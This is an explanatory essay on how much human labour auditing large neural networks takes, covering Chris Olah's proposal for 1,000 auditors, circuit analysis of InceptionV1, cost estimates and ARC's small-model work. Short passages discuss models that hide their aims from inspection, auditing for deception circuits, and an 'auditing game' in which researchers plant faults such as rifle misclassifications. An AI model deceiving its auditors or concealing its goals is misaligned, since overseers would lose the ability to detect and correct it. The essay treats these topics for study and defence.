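# Human auditing of large neural networks: how much labour it takes and when the stakes justify it

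## What a human audit of a neural network is, and the case for a very large one

In a human audit of a neural network, people examine a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to find its faults and inform a decision about using it. Neural networks do things that nobody knows how to program directly, such as recognising what is in a photograph, and their developers often cannot explain how a network arrives at a given result. That matters more as people hand networks decisions with serious consequences. The machine learning researcher Chris Olah had led the interpretability team at OpenAI and had just helped to start the AI company Anthropic when he discussed the problem in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). He said that having 1,000 people audit networks systematically did not seem "entirely crazy" where the stakes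 were high.

### Neurons, parameters and circuits

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for example, takes the colour values of a photograph's pixels and returns a score for each label it can assign, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Between the two lie layers of neurons, which are small units of calculation. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each one by a fixed number and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it becomes the neuron's output; if not, the output is zero. For a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ:

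output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b are parameters, the numbers inside a network that training sets, rather than a programmer. Training starts with roughly random values and makes small adjustments to them, over a very large set of examples, until the network's answers improve. The language models behind chatbots also contain other kinds of unit, but these too do arithmetic on parameters.

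Anyone with access to a neural network can read every parameter and still not know why it behaves as it does. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares this to having software without its source code. A programmer normally writes instructions that other people can read, and a compiler turns them into machine code. Training goes straight from a goal to the equivalent of machine code, so the readable version never exists. If the weight from neuron 447 to neuron 12 were 0.8, a reader could tell that activity in the first raises activity in the second, but not whether the pair has to do with dogs, traffic lights or skin colour. According to *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), reverse engineering a network requires understanding first the neurons and then the weights that connect them. Even a correct reading of one weight explains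 little about the whole network, because its answer depends on thousands of neurons at once and on an input that nobody may have seen before.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run many images through the network and collect those that excite the neuron most, or they start from random noise and adjust the image step by step until the neuron responds strongly. They hope to find a feature, which is something the network represents internally. Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron covering a different orientation.

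Other neurons respond to several different things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They make weights hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation. InceptionV1 has a car detector that draws on window detectors for the upper part of its field of view and on wheel detectors for the lower part. The network also has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each pathway suppresses the other, and later neurons respond to dog heads facing either direction.

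These descriptions could be plausible but wrong, so it matters that some of them have passed tests. Olah reported that when his team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports a more demanding test, in which researchers worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves and set the weights of an artificial version by hand. Its neurons behaved approximately like the originals across a range of curve radii and orientations. Explaining a network's behaviour by its internal workings is called mechanistic interpretability, and it is the craft Olah had in mind for the auditors.

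### How an audit differs from a test

The word "audit" is sometimes used more broadly in this field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concerns third-party assessment of the safety and security practices of whole AI companies, with graded levels of assurance. Olah's proposal calls for a narrower meaning, an examination of a model that aims both to find faults and to inform a decision about using it. Tracing a circuit out of curiosity is research, and it becomes part of an audit only when someone is waiting to make such a decision.

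Auditors may run benchmark tests, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks with known answers, but a benchmark test alone is not an audit. Olah complained in the 80,000 Hours interview that tests reach only the cases that are already in the data or that somebody thought to include. His example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. His team looked inside it and found neurons for almost every trait that United States law protects against discrimination, including pregnancy, parenthood and mental health. Machine learning researchers were already watching for bias by race and gender, but few would have thought to check whether an image model treated parents differently. A neuron that responds to signs of parenthood does not prove that the model discriminates against parents, but it gives an auditor a reason to test for it. The team also found that about 5% of the model's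 last layer had to do with geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed.

Red teaming is closer to auditing. A red team tries to provoke bad behaviour, for example by writing prompts that might get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. Finding such behaviour proves that a fault exists, but finding none is harder to interpret, because the model may be sound or the team may have been unlucky or short of ideas. An auditor can use the same methods, but should also tell the person making the decision how thorough the search was and how much confidence a clean result justifies.

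A person can also check a model's individual outputs, as when a bank employee reviews each loan refusal that a model recommends. This protects the applicant but does not produce a verdict on the model. Checking outputs takes more labour the more people use the model, whereas auditing a given version takes the same amount whether it makes a thousand decisions or a billion. Heavy use therefore strengthens the case for an audit, at least until the developer changes the model and auditors have to redo some of the work.

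### Accounting for every part, or answering one question

Audits range from exhaustive ones, meant to account for every part of a network, to limited ones, meant to answer one stated question. InceptionV1 can illustrate both.

An exhaustive audit of InceptionV1 would establish what each of its roughly 10,000 neurons responds to and then explain the weights between them. Olah and colleagues asked, in effect, what would happen if researchers spent "thousands of hours" tracing every neuron and its connections, and they began the work. In his 2020 slides, Olah reported that the team understood about 3,000 of the neurons "quite well", under a third of the total, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers, where features are simplest. InceptionV1 was a small network even then. He added that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and challenged the field to fully understand one.

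An animal shelter might want the limited audit if it planned to sort photographs with InceptionV1 and worried only that the network might label a car as a cat. The auditors could begin with the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. They would follow its outgoing weights to look for later neurons that separate the two, then test the network on pictures of cars that strongly activate this neuron. They could mostly ignore the curve detectors and the dog circuit. The shelter would learn nothing about how the network handles, say, rabbits. Even the answer about cats and cars might be incomplete, because the network could label a car as a cat through other neurons that the auditors never inspected.

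On 80,000 Hours, Olah describes a similar series of progressively less ambitious goals for much more powerful systems. The most ambitious is to understand everything that goes on inside a model and be confident that none of it is unsafe. The next is to understand one part of it well enough to tell whether the model is being manipulative. The least ambitious is to look for problems and catch them some of the time. The important quantity for this last goal is the detection rate, the chance that an audit finds a serious fault if there is one. An audit with a modest detection rate can still be worth doing, but a clean report from it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

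### A second chance before deployment

The idea that auditors might catch a bad model in time is older than the proposal to hire 1,000 of them. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). He wrote the text after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. In this account, interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", a golf term for a second try at a stroke. Before releasing a model, they examine it with every interpretability tool they have. If it has learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they throw it away and train another. Ideally, they would audit continually as they built more capable systems, rather than waiting until just before release.

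According to Hubinger, the second chance helps with ordinary faults as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. An audit would be most valuable for a model that hides its aims from inspection, but Hubinger's account gives the least reason to expect the second chance to help there.

Olah's team at OpenAI had a method for testing how good auditors are, which Hubinger describes as the "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools but not looking at any cases where the network goes wrong. The aim was for the tools to catch problems reliably, not just when a researcher happened to stumble on one.

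Unlike most evidence about audits, the game has a known right answer. Researchers can therefore estimate a detection rate by repeating it many times with different networks and auditors and counting the successes. But the estimate applies to planted faults. The second researcher knows there is a change to find, which helps in deciding when to keep looking, whereas auditors of a real model have no such assurance. A person also made the change in one deliberate step, and a fault that emerges over a long training run may be more diffuse.

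### The proposal for 1,000 people

By 2021 the difficulty was the size of the models. Olah estimated in the 80,000 Hours interview that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Wiblin asked how the analysis could scale to models that large.

Olah's simplest suggestion was to continue circuit analysis as it stood. He thought this was more promising than it looked because of certain regularities in large networks, but it was not what he would "bet most on". He had more hope for finding larger structures, something like the tissues of a body, that would let researchers pick out the regions worth inspecting closely. Wiblin then raised automation, which Olah considered a good fallback but not his favourite option. Olah mentioned "throwing more humans at the problem" and the figure of 1,000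 only when Wiblin asked whether there was anything else.

The proposal was tentative and came last on a list. Olah did not say how he ranked it against the other items, and his remark about betting referred to circuit analysis in its existing form. But a workforce of auditors would mainly supply labour for that analysis, so some of his caution must apply to the proposal too. In his 2023 talk, Olah mentioned automation, modular structure and recurring patterns as ways to extend the analysis to large models, but not a large workforce. By then he was less worried about scale than about superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons.

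Wiblin went further than Olah and asked why, if ten people were working on the problem, there couldn't be 10,000 or 100,000. Ten was about right, since Olah had counted roughly that many researchers on circuits projects the year before. Wiblin thought this growth might even happen naturally once neural networks made up a large part of the economy, if auditing helped them work better. Olah answered that a considerable number of people must already analyse the security of the internet, and Wiblin added the example of people who design cars to avoid crashes and injuries.

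The comparisons support part of the case, since societies readily pay for large specialised workforces when a technology is both dangerous and too useful to give up. However, neither man put a number on either workforce, and interpretability had no equivalent of crashing a car into a wall and measuring the result. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described interpretability as a field without agreement on which questions are important or how to recognise a valid answer, so a thousand new recruits would have had no settled procedure to learn. Wiblin's proviso was also unmet at the time. Olah knew of cases in which interpretability had revealed a concern, but of no compelling case in which the discovery had led to a better system. He regarded his work on small circuits partly as a demonstration that understanding was possible at all, which society would want to see before it paid for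 more.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Olah nor Wiblin laid the case out formally. Spelled out, it needs five premises.

1. The work can be divided among people. A thousand auditors are useful only if each can take a portion of the network, or a portion of the questions, and report something that the others can build on. Circuits that run through several layers may not split so conveniently, and two auditors may simply find the same fault twice. (See "Whether more auditors find more faults".)

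2. The total is affordable. Take a person-year, one person's work for a year, as 1,800 hours and $250,000, both round figures for illustration. Olah's 1,000 people then cost $250 million a year and Wiblin's 100,000 cost $25 billion. Whether either sum buys a finished audit depends on how many hours a large network demands. (See "How the labour grows with the size of the model" and, for narrower audits, "What audits of a single question take in practice".)

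3. People would find the faults that matter. Time spent on a network does not guarantee understanding, and the features an auditor can name may not be the ones behind the dangerous behaviour. (See "Whether people can understand a network, given enough time".)

4. No cheaper method does as well. Ordinary testing is one competitor. The more serious one is an automated auditor, an AI system that carries out audit work on another model. (See "Whether machines can do the auditors' work".)

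5. The finding could change a decision whose stakes exceed the cost. If a company would release its model whatever the auditors reported, the second chance in Hubinger's account does not exist. (See "When an audit is worth its cost" and "How laws and standards match scrutiny to the importance of a decision".)

The case for 1,000 people requires all five conditions. If the work is hard to divide, or an exhaustive audit would cost too much, a small team can still take on a narrow question, such as the one about cats and cars. But if people cannot find the important faults, or nobody would act on them, a smaller audit would also be a mistake, though it would cost less.

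## How the labour grows with the size of the model

In 2021, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters. A hypothetical language model with 200 billion parameters has room for four million circuits of that size. After explaining them all, auditors would still have to work out how they fit together. An exhaustive audit is affordable only if the labour grows much more slowly than the model, or if its funders have a very large budget.

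### Clearer features and repeated patterns

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah gave a reason why circuit analysis might work on larger models than these numbers suggest. He had often found that the features of stronger models were crisper and easier to understand. He thought weak networks lacked the capacity to represent the distinctions their task called for, so their features were muddled and several were crammed into the same neuron. A larger model has more features to study, but if he was right, each one takes an auditor less time.

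The best evidence Olah could offer was work by Jacob Hilton and others, who trained models on increasingly diverse data and found that the features became more interpretable. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger adds that Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker image classifier. Both give little support to a claim about language models, because Hilton's experiment varied the data rather than the size of the network, and two image classifiers are too few to establish a trend.

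Olah also did not expect the trend to continue indefinitely. According to Hubinger, he thought very simple models were easy to understand, somewhat larger ones were confusing, and models then became clearer until they reached roughly human performance. He guessed that beyond that point models' concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people. The time per feature could then rise again in the most capable models, which are the ones people would most want to audit.

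His other reason was that networks repeat the same patterns. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares this to finding one function pasted into many places in a computer program. A reader who spots the copies needs to understand the function only once.

InceptionV1's curve detectors, which come in ten orientations, show how this works. The weights between one layer of curve detectors and the next rotate along with them. Suppose that ten early detectors feed ten later ones, which makes 100 pairs. Each early detector excites the later one with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. What matters is the angle between the two, so to a good approximation:

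weight from a to b = weight from T(a) to T(b)

where T turns both detectors by the same amount. A researcher can study ten relationships and get the other 90 almost free. Olah said that symmetries of this kind simplified the curve circuits 50-fold. At that rate a circuit of 50,000 parameters comes down to about 1,000, and the four million circuits in the illustration come down to the work of 80,000.

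Someone has to find the families first, however, and Olah and colleagues report that this can take a lot of poring through neurons. The copies may also be inexact, and an auditor who studies only the template will miss a slight difference in one neuron's wiring or a small exception. That is tolerable in research but worrying in an audit, because a fault could well be in such an exception.

It is also unclear how far the factor of 50 applies outside image models. Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers of InceptionV1 and less so in the middle layers, where mirror-image pairs become common. Language models have no obvious equivalent of rotating an image. Developers could build more symmetry into a network, and Olah and colleagues think the right design might make early vision another ten times simpler to understand. They trained a network with built-in rotated copies and found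 familiar features, including curve detectors. Its accuracy was very poor, but they had not tried to tune it.

### What understanding costs beside training

In 2020 the AI safety researchers Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah argued online about whether this kind of work could ever be practical. Filan wanted developers to understand their systems mechanistically before the systems could do any damage, and to hold back the dangerous ones. Shah thought the research was useful and wanted more people to do it, but he doubted that it would prevent a catastrophe the way Filan described, partly because of the labour it would take.

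Shah first suggested that understanding a model would cost about 100 times as much as training it, even if Filan's research went perfectly, and called this prohibitive. Filan agreed that this was probably somewhat too expensive, but thought the estimate was too high if it came from OpenAI's work on image classifiers. Shah answered that he had made the number up, and that an estimate based on the existing work would be far higher. Researchers had probably spent around 10 person-years on one image classifier, while training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50.

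10 person-years × $250,000 = $2.5 million

$2.5 million ÷ $50 = 50,000

He then listed corrections that would bring the figure down. He allowed at most a factor of two for the salaries of the people who did the training, which the $50 left out, because he expected computing to become the larger expense. He allowed up to another factor of two for hyperparameter tuning, the trial runs that developers use to choose training settings. Collecting the data might be worth a factor of ten, though he wasn't sure how to count it. He made no allowance for inefficient training code, because a developer spending $100 million on a run would already have optimised it. Shah did not combine the corrections, but together they come to a factor of 40, which leaves a ratio of 1,250.

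Neither number is a general property of neural networks. The 10 person-years included much of the work of inventing the methods, which does not have to be repeated, but they produced only a partial understanding of the network. And $50 is so little that almost any professional labour looks expensive by comparison, since one hour of an auditor's time costs about $139 at the rate used here.

### How the ratio changes as models grow

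Shah worried more that the labour of understanding a network would grow faster than the network's size, so that human effort would take up an ever larger share of the cost of a well-understood system. He thought that if the network divided cleanly into modules, the labour would grow in proportion to its size and the cost ratio might stay the same, but he considered this less likely.

A little algebra makes the disagreement easier to follow. Let N be the number of parameters. Suppose that the cost of understanding grows as N to the power a, and the cost of training as N to the power b. Then:

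cost ratio = constant × Nᵃ ÷ Nᵇ = constant × Nᵃ⁻ᵇ

The ratio rises if a is larger than b, stays level if they are equal and falls if a is smaller. In the first argument, Shah in effect assumed that b was 1. Filan replied that training effort should grow faster than the network's size, because each training step takes longer in a larger network and a larger network probably also needs more steps.

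He then made a rough estimate of b from published measurements of language models. Their loss, a measure of prediction error, scaled as the training budget to the power −0.05 when only the budget was limited, and as the number of parameters, N, to the power −0.08 when only size was limited. If these two expressions can be set equal, the budget grows as N to the power 0.08 ÷ 0.05, or 1.6. Filan said that it was "not at all obvious" to him that they could. Shah found the estimate reasonable and accepted that the cost of understanding might therefore fall relative to the cost of training, but he doubted that it would.

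The table below applies Filan's exponent to Shah's starting figures, for a hypothetical model 10,000 times larger than the image classifier. Training it would cost about $126 million. The exponents for understanding are illustrative, because nobody in the exchange had measured one.

| How the labour of understanding grows | Cost of understanding the larger model | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than size (a = 0.8) | $4 billion | 32 |
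| In proportion to size (a = 1) | $25 billion | 200 |
| As fast as training cost (a = 1.6) | $6.3 trillion | 50,000 |
| As the square of size (a = 2) | $250 trillion | 2 million |

With proportional growth, the ratio of the cost of understanding a model to the cost of training it falls from 50,000 to 200, as Filan's argument implies. But the cost of understanding rises from $2.5 million to $25 billion, enough to pay Wiblin's 100,000 people for a year. The ratio falls because training costs rise even faster. Anyone who has to hire the auditors will care about the total cost as well as the ratio.

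The two men also measured size differently. Filan wrote about neurons, whereas Shah thought the number of parameters was a better guide to the difficulty, because a neuron with more inputs is probably harder to understand. Doubling the number of neurons in every layer of a simple network roughly quadruples the connections, and therefore the parameters, so labour that grows with the square of the number of neurons may grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

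### Modules and lessons learned

Filan hoped to keep the labour down mainly through modularity, and he was researching how to make networks modular and how to identify the modules. In a modular network, neurons connect densely to others in their own group and sparsely to the rest. Auditors then need to understand only each new module and its few outside connections, whereas if every part interacts with every other, each addition creates new work throughout the network. Shah suspected that people would struggle to recognise the modules even where they existed.

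Shah had opened with the example of a laptop, which engineers design to be understandable but which he still could not explain at the mechanistic level despite long training in computer science. Filan replied that no single person needs to understand the whole machine, as long as some people understand the components and others understand how the larger subsystems combine. Shah dropped the analogy, saying he had only wanted to convey that the task was hard. Filan's answer is encouraging for large audits because it describes a way to divide the work. However, a laptop's designers decided where each subsystem begins and ends, while training a neural network produces no such plan.

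Filan also expected later audits to take less labour because researchers would know what to look for. Shah agreed that some of the work would not have to be repeated. He suggested that developers could train a moderately capable network, work out what its modules do and reuse them in a more capable one, which would spread the labour of understanding them over several models. But he thought that building a system entirely from modules that people had understood one at a time would be too slow to compete with ordinary training.

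Some of Shah's objections were about difficulties that a parameter count doesn't capture. A system better than people at its task may use concepts that people lack, and it may work on data that they don't perceive naturally, such as DNA. Any simplified description of a module also leaves something out, which could hide a problem. Filan answered that specialists usually understand the data in their own field. To deal with the omissions, he suggested retraining each module to match its description more closely, in the hope that any remaining errors would make the system perform worse rather than fail disastrously. Shah guessed that this wouldn't work very well, because he suspected that every good description would leave something out.

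Shah imagined a law against building systems above a certain size unless people understood them mechanistically, and argued that such a law would be easier to accept if understanding them took less labour. Filan objected that if understanding remained extremely laborious, other restrictions would look better, so a modest reduction in labour would change nothing. By this reasoning, reducing a ratio from 50,000 to 5,000 might have no practical effect, while reducing it from 5 to 0.5 could have a large one.

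### What a training budget would buy

Shah's example of a model that costs $100 million to train reflects a more recent scale. If understanding a model costs 50,000 times as much as training it, understanding this one would cost $5 trillion and take 20 million person-years. At the corrected ratio of 1,250 it would cost $125 billion, and at Shah's original guess of 100 it would cost $10 billion, or 40,000 person-years. For a hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train, each of these figures would be ten times larger.

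By contrast, Olah's 1,000 people cost $250 million a year, which is 2.5 times the price of the $100 million training run but a quarter of the price of the $1 billion run. A developer that could afford to train the larger model could probably afford to employ them. But these figures don't show whether the workers would finish. Finding that out requires estimating the tasks directly rather than extrapolating from one image classifier.

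### A bill for one million features

The figures in this estimate are illustrative. Suppose software has already extracted a model's one million features. For each feature, two people working separately each spend half an hour looking at the examples that activate it and writing down what it represents.

1,000,000 features × 2 people × 0.5 hours = 1 million hours

At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 556 person-years, or $139 million. Olah's 1,000 people would be done in under seven months.

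A list of features does not explain how the model uses them, though. Suppose each feature has 100 connections worth checking and one person spends five minutes on each connection.

1,000,000 features × 100 connections × 5 minutes ≈ 8.3 million hours

This adds about 4,630 person-years, or $1.16 billion, for a total of about 5,190 person-years and $1.3 billion. The same 1,000 people would need a little over five years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Finishing in one year would take more than 5,000 people, assuming they could divide the work without slowing each other down.

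Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Change | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,190 | $1.3 billion |
| One reader per feature instead of two | 4,910 | $1.2 billion |
| 10 connections per feature | 1,020 | $255 million |
| 1,000 connections per feature | 46,900 | $11.7 billion |
| 10 million features, 100 connections each | 51,900 | $13 billion |
| Repeated patterns save 98% of connection checks | 650 | $162 million |
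| Every possible pair of features checked once | 23 million | $5.8 trillion |

Halving the number of readers reduces the total labour by only about 5%, because checking connections accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it. The important assumption is that checking 100 connections per feature is enough. A million features can form about 500 billion pairs, and the estimate holds only if auditors can ignore all but 100 million of them. If they cannot tell in advance which ones to ignore, the audit is infeasible. But if Olah's 50-fold simplification applied to all the connections, the whole audit would take his proposed workforce less than a year.

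The number of connections per feature also determines how the cost grows. If each feature has 100 connections whatever the size of the model, ten times as many features take ten times as much labour. If each feature instead connects to a fixed share of the others, 100 connections in a model with a million features become 1,000 in a model with ten million. The total number of connections then rises a hundredfold, and the cost reaches about $117 billion. The first case is Shah's best case, and the second is the one he expected. Which one applies depends on how networks are wired rather than on how fast people work.

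The five minutes may be optimistic too. A connection between two clear features, such as a wheel and a car, might take seconds, but one between two vague features might take a day and still be unexplained. The estimate leaves out time for features that act together, disagreements between readers, training and management. Above all, it assumes that half an hour of reading produces a correct description, a question covered in "Whether people can understand a network, given enough time".

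### The Linux kernel as a yardstick

Hubinger also reports that Olah imagined researchers turning a network back into code that people could read. Olah warned that the code might be gigantic, on the scale of the entire Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The comparison is only illustrative, since he did not calculate how long the code for any particular network would be.

A June 2026 development version of the Linux kernel had about 43.2 million lines across all its files, according to the technology writer sk in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. About 32.4 million of them were code, and most of the rest were comments and blank lines. Jack Ganssle, discussing a book on code review, reports that engineers in a Cisco study got their best results at about 300 lines an hour or less. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends staying under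 500 lines an hour and reviewing about 200 lines at a time, because reviewers find fewer defects per line when they are given more code at once.

32.4 million lines ÷ 300 lines an hour = 108,000 hours

On these numbers, an exhaustive audit would take 60 person-years and cost $15 million. Split among 1,000 auditors, the work comes to 108 hours each, or less than three weeks. The audit looks cheap, at barely 1% of the estimate for a million features.

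The comparison understates the labour of auditing a neural network, because the kernel is already written in readable code. Its functions have names, nearly five million lines of comments explain them, and programmers arranged the code so that others could maintain it. Auditors of a network would first have to produce the equivalent. One of the programs that sk used to count lines also estimates, with a standard formula, that developing the kernel from scratch would take 595 people 220 months, or roughly 10,900 person-years, and cost about $1.47 billion. By this crude measure, writing the kernel takes about 180 times as much labour as reading it once. The labour of turning a network into readable code probably falls between the two, since the network already works but nobody has documented it.

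A review rate is also a poor guide to how long it takes to understand a whole program. Reviewers can pass a function that looks correct by itself without noticing that it misbehaves in combination with another function thousands of files away. If following such dependencies limited auditors to 50 lines an hour (an invented figure), auditing the kernel would take 360 person-years and cost $90 million.

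An auditor of the kernel can save labour by skipping code that the machine in question does not use. The kernel is large mainly because it contains drivers for many kinds of hardware. The code for AMD graphics cards alone runs to about 6.35 million lines, which the auditor can leave unread if the machine has no AMD card. The parts of a neural network are not labelled by function, so its auditor must first establish which ones are irrelevant.

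Updates to the kernel are also easier to handle than updates to a network. Between version 7.1 and the development version of 7.2, the kernel gained about 563,000 lines, which a single reviewer could read in roughly a year, and programmers can list which lines have changed. Further training can shift parameters throughout a network, and auditors could not tell from a list of the shifts which of their explanations still held.

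### A manual as long as the model

The kernel may also be far too small a comparison for a large language model. In an online discussion of interpretability, one commenter argued that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably can't be much shorter than the network itself. For a 10-terabyte model, that would be about 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. The commenter did not explain why in that discussion, but one plausible reason is that a full explanation has to include every unrelated fact and habit the model has stored. If there are millions of these, even a good theory of how the model retrieves facts would not replace the list.

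The same commenter acknowledged that human concepts might shorten the manual 100-fold, to 100,000 books, because a writer can say "French grammar" without explaining it to a reader who knows French. It might also be possible to write entries only on request.

Comparing these lengths with the kernel gives a very rough estimate of the labour. The kernel's source files take up about 1.6 gigabytes, so a 10-terabyte manual would be as long as some 6,300 kernels. Reading it at the code-review rate would take about 376,000 person-years and cost $94 billion. The shortened version would take about 3,760 person-years and cost $940 million. This is close to the estimated cost for a million features, but both numbers rest on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the agreement means little. Neither reading estimate includes the cost of writing the manual.

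Another participant in the discussion replied that the accuracy an explanation needs depends on its purpose. To audit a model for deception, it might be enough to identify the circuits involved in deceiving people and detect when they are active, which could mean explaining only 0.0001% of the network. That share of the 10-terabyte manual is 10 megabytes, or ten books, which one person could read in about 680 hours at the same rate. The participant thought that other uses, such as methods that keep working when developers train a model against them, would still require nearly complete understanding.

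The 0.0001% figure is illustrative, and it covers only the part of the model that auditors must explain once they have found it. Finding that part could take much more labour than explaining it. A model might deceive people through several circuits, or through parts that also have harmless functions, and an auditor who fully understood one of them could still give a false assurance about the rest. Even so, if the search made the task a thousand times larger, the total would be about 680,000 hours, or 380 person-years, which a staff of 1,000 could complete in under five months.

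## Whether people can understand a network, given enough time

All of these estimates assume that auditors who spend the required hours will reach correct explanations. The evidence for this is mixed. Researchers have understood a circuit of 50,000 parameters well enough to write their own version of it, but specialists still haven't managed to explain a whole network of 432 parameters. Much of the difference comes from what each group accepted as an explanation.

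### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1's curve detectors are the best evidence that people can understand a network. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues focused on ten of these neurons in one layer. They wanted to show that the neurons respond to curves of any colour or texture and have no important second function.

The researchers used several methods because any single method could have misled them. For example, many of the photographs that activated one neuron most strongly were of clocks, so someone who looked only at these might have called it a clock detector. The researchers traced which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to each response and found that the curves in the picture were responsible. They also drew curves of varying radius and orientation, some of which produced responses 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average.

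Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand for one neuron, without seeing how strongly it had responded to them. His labels matched the neuron's strong responses well, but the neuron also responded to many images in which he had seen no suitable curve. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. When the team visualised what had activated the neuron, they found subtle curves he had missed in many of those images.

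Half an hour per feature, the figure used in the estimate for a million features, therefore looks optimistic. At ten seconds per image, a pace assumed for illustration, labelling 800 images for one test of one neuron takes 2.2 hours. Half an hour may be enough to write a plausible label, but checking it takes longer. Curves are also unusually easy to study, because everyone knows what a curve is and a computer can draw any number of them.

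The next step was to explain how the weights produce this behaviour. InceptionV1 first detects edges, then builds them into lines and small curves, and then combines these into the final curve detectors. A curve detector receives positive weights from line detectors that lie along its curve. For the hand-set version in *Curve Circuits*, Olah wrote a small program that covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, and Cammarata extended it.

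The explanation produced working curve detectors, which is strong evidence that it is right, since a vague or mistaken one probably would not have. But the artificial detectors handled colours and textures less well than the original neurons, so the researchers had reproduced the main algorithm without all of its behaviour. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the original neurons' response by several standard deviations. An auditor would want to know about this weakness, since someone might exploit it to fool the network.

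The researchers also had not found all the curve detectors, and they had noticed gaps in the range of orientations that the ten neurons covered. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that separate the mixed activity of many neurons into cleaner features. They revealed further curve detectors that filled in gaps, and split some of the neurons with several meanings into simpler parts. More hours spent inspecting individual neurons would not have revealed these features, so finding them required a new method.

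Even then, the network as a whole remained unexplained. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists understanding it on a "zoomed out scale" as future work, five years after Olah challenged the field to understand one network completely. CLIP, the larger image model, can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but researchers found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a simple combination, such as "California" plus "city", that would explain how.

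### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, applied a much stricter standard to much smaller networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC trained on simple tasks. The largest model that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into a 432-parameter model but failed to understand it fully.

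Both models find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 8, 5, 6, the correct answer is "fourth". The model reads the numbers one at a time and keeps a record, h, in a small group of neurons. When it reads a new number x, it updates the record:

new h = max(0, A × old h + B × x)

After reading the last number, the model multiplies the record by C to get a score for each position, and gives the position with the highest score as its answer. A, B and C are tables of weights. The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons and reads lists of ten numbers, so A contains 256 weights, B contains 16 and C contains 160.

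ARC regards an explanation as a way to estimate a model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, rather than by running it on examples and generalising from the results. It tests the estimate in two ways. An explanation passes the sampling test if its estimate is at least as close to the true accuracy as one made from random examples with the same amount of computation. For the surprise test, ARC counts, in bits, everything the explanation leaves to chance, including any fact about the weights that the researchers had to look up because they could not deduce it. One yes-or-no check adds about one bit. ARC calls an explanation complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

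A model with ten parameters passes both tests. It reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller, and it gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 lists. Its decision depends on the difference between its two scores:

difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

The coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients must be almost equal. They match to about one part in 2,048, and this small mismatch accounts for the errors.

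The researchers used 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four simple regions and 22 for the two close matches. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about what training put into the network. Their estimate took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to match it.

The researchers could not continue checking regions one by one, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the calculation gets deeper. For the 32-parameter model, which takes three numbers as input, they saved work by using approximate symmetries. This was enough to roughly match sampling, but they were less certain that they had fully understood the model.

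For the 432-parameter model, which is right 95.3% of the time, the researchers looked instead for what individual neurons record. They could describe this for five of the 16 neurons. The table shows approximately what those five would contain after the model processes the made-up list 3, 8, 5, 6.

| Neuron | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 8 |
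| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds all the earlier ones, if it does | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 2 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the second most recent number | 2 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the third most recent number | 0 |

Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Here neuron 1 differs from neuron 7, so the number it leaves out, 8, must be the largest. Without 8, the maximum is 6. The researchers extended this idea to build their own 22-neuron model, which leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. It is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained model.

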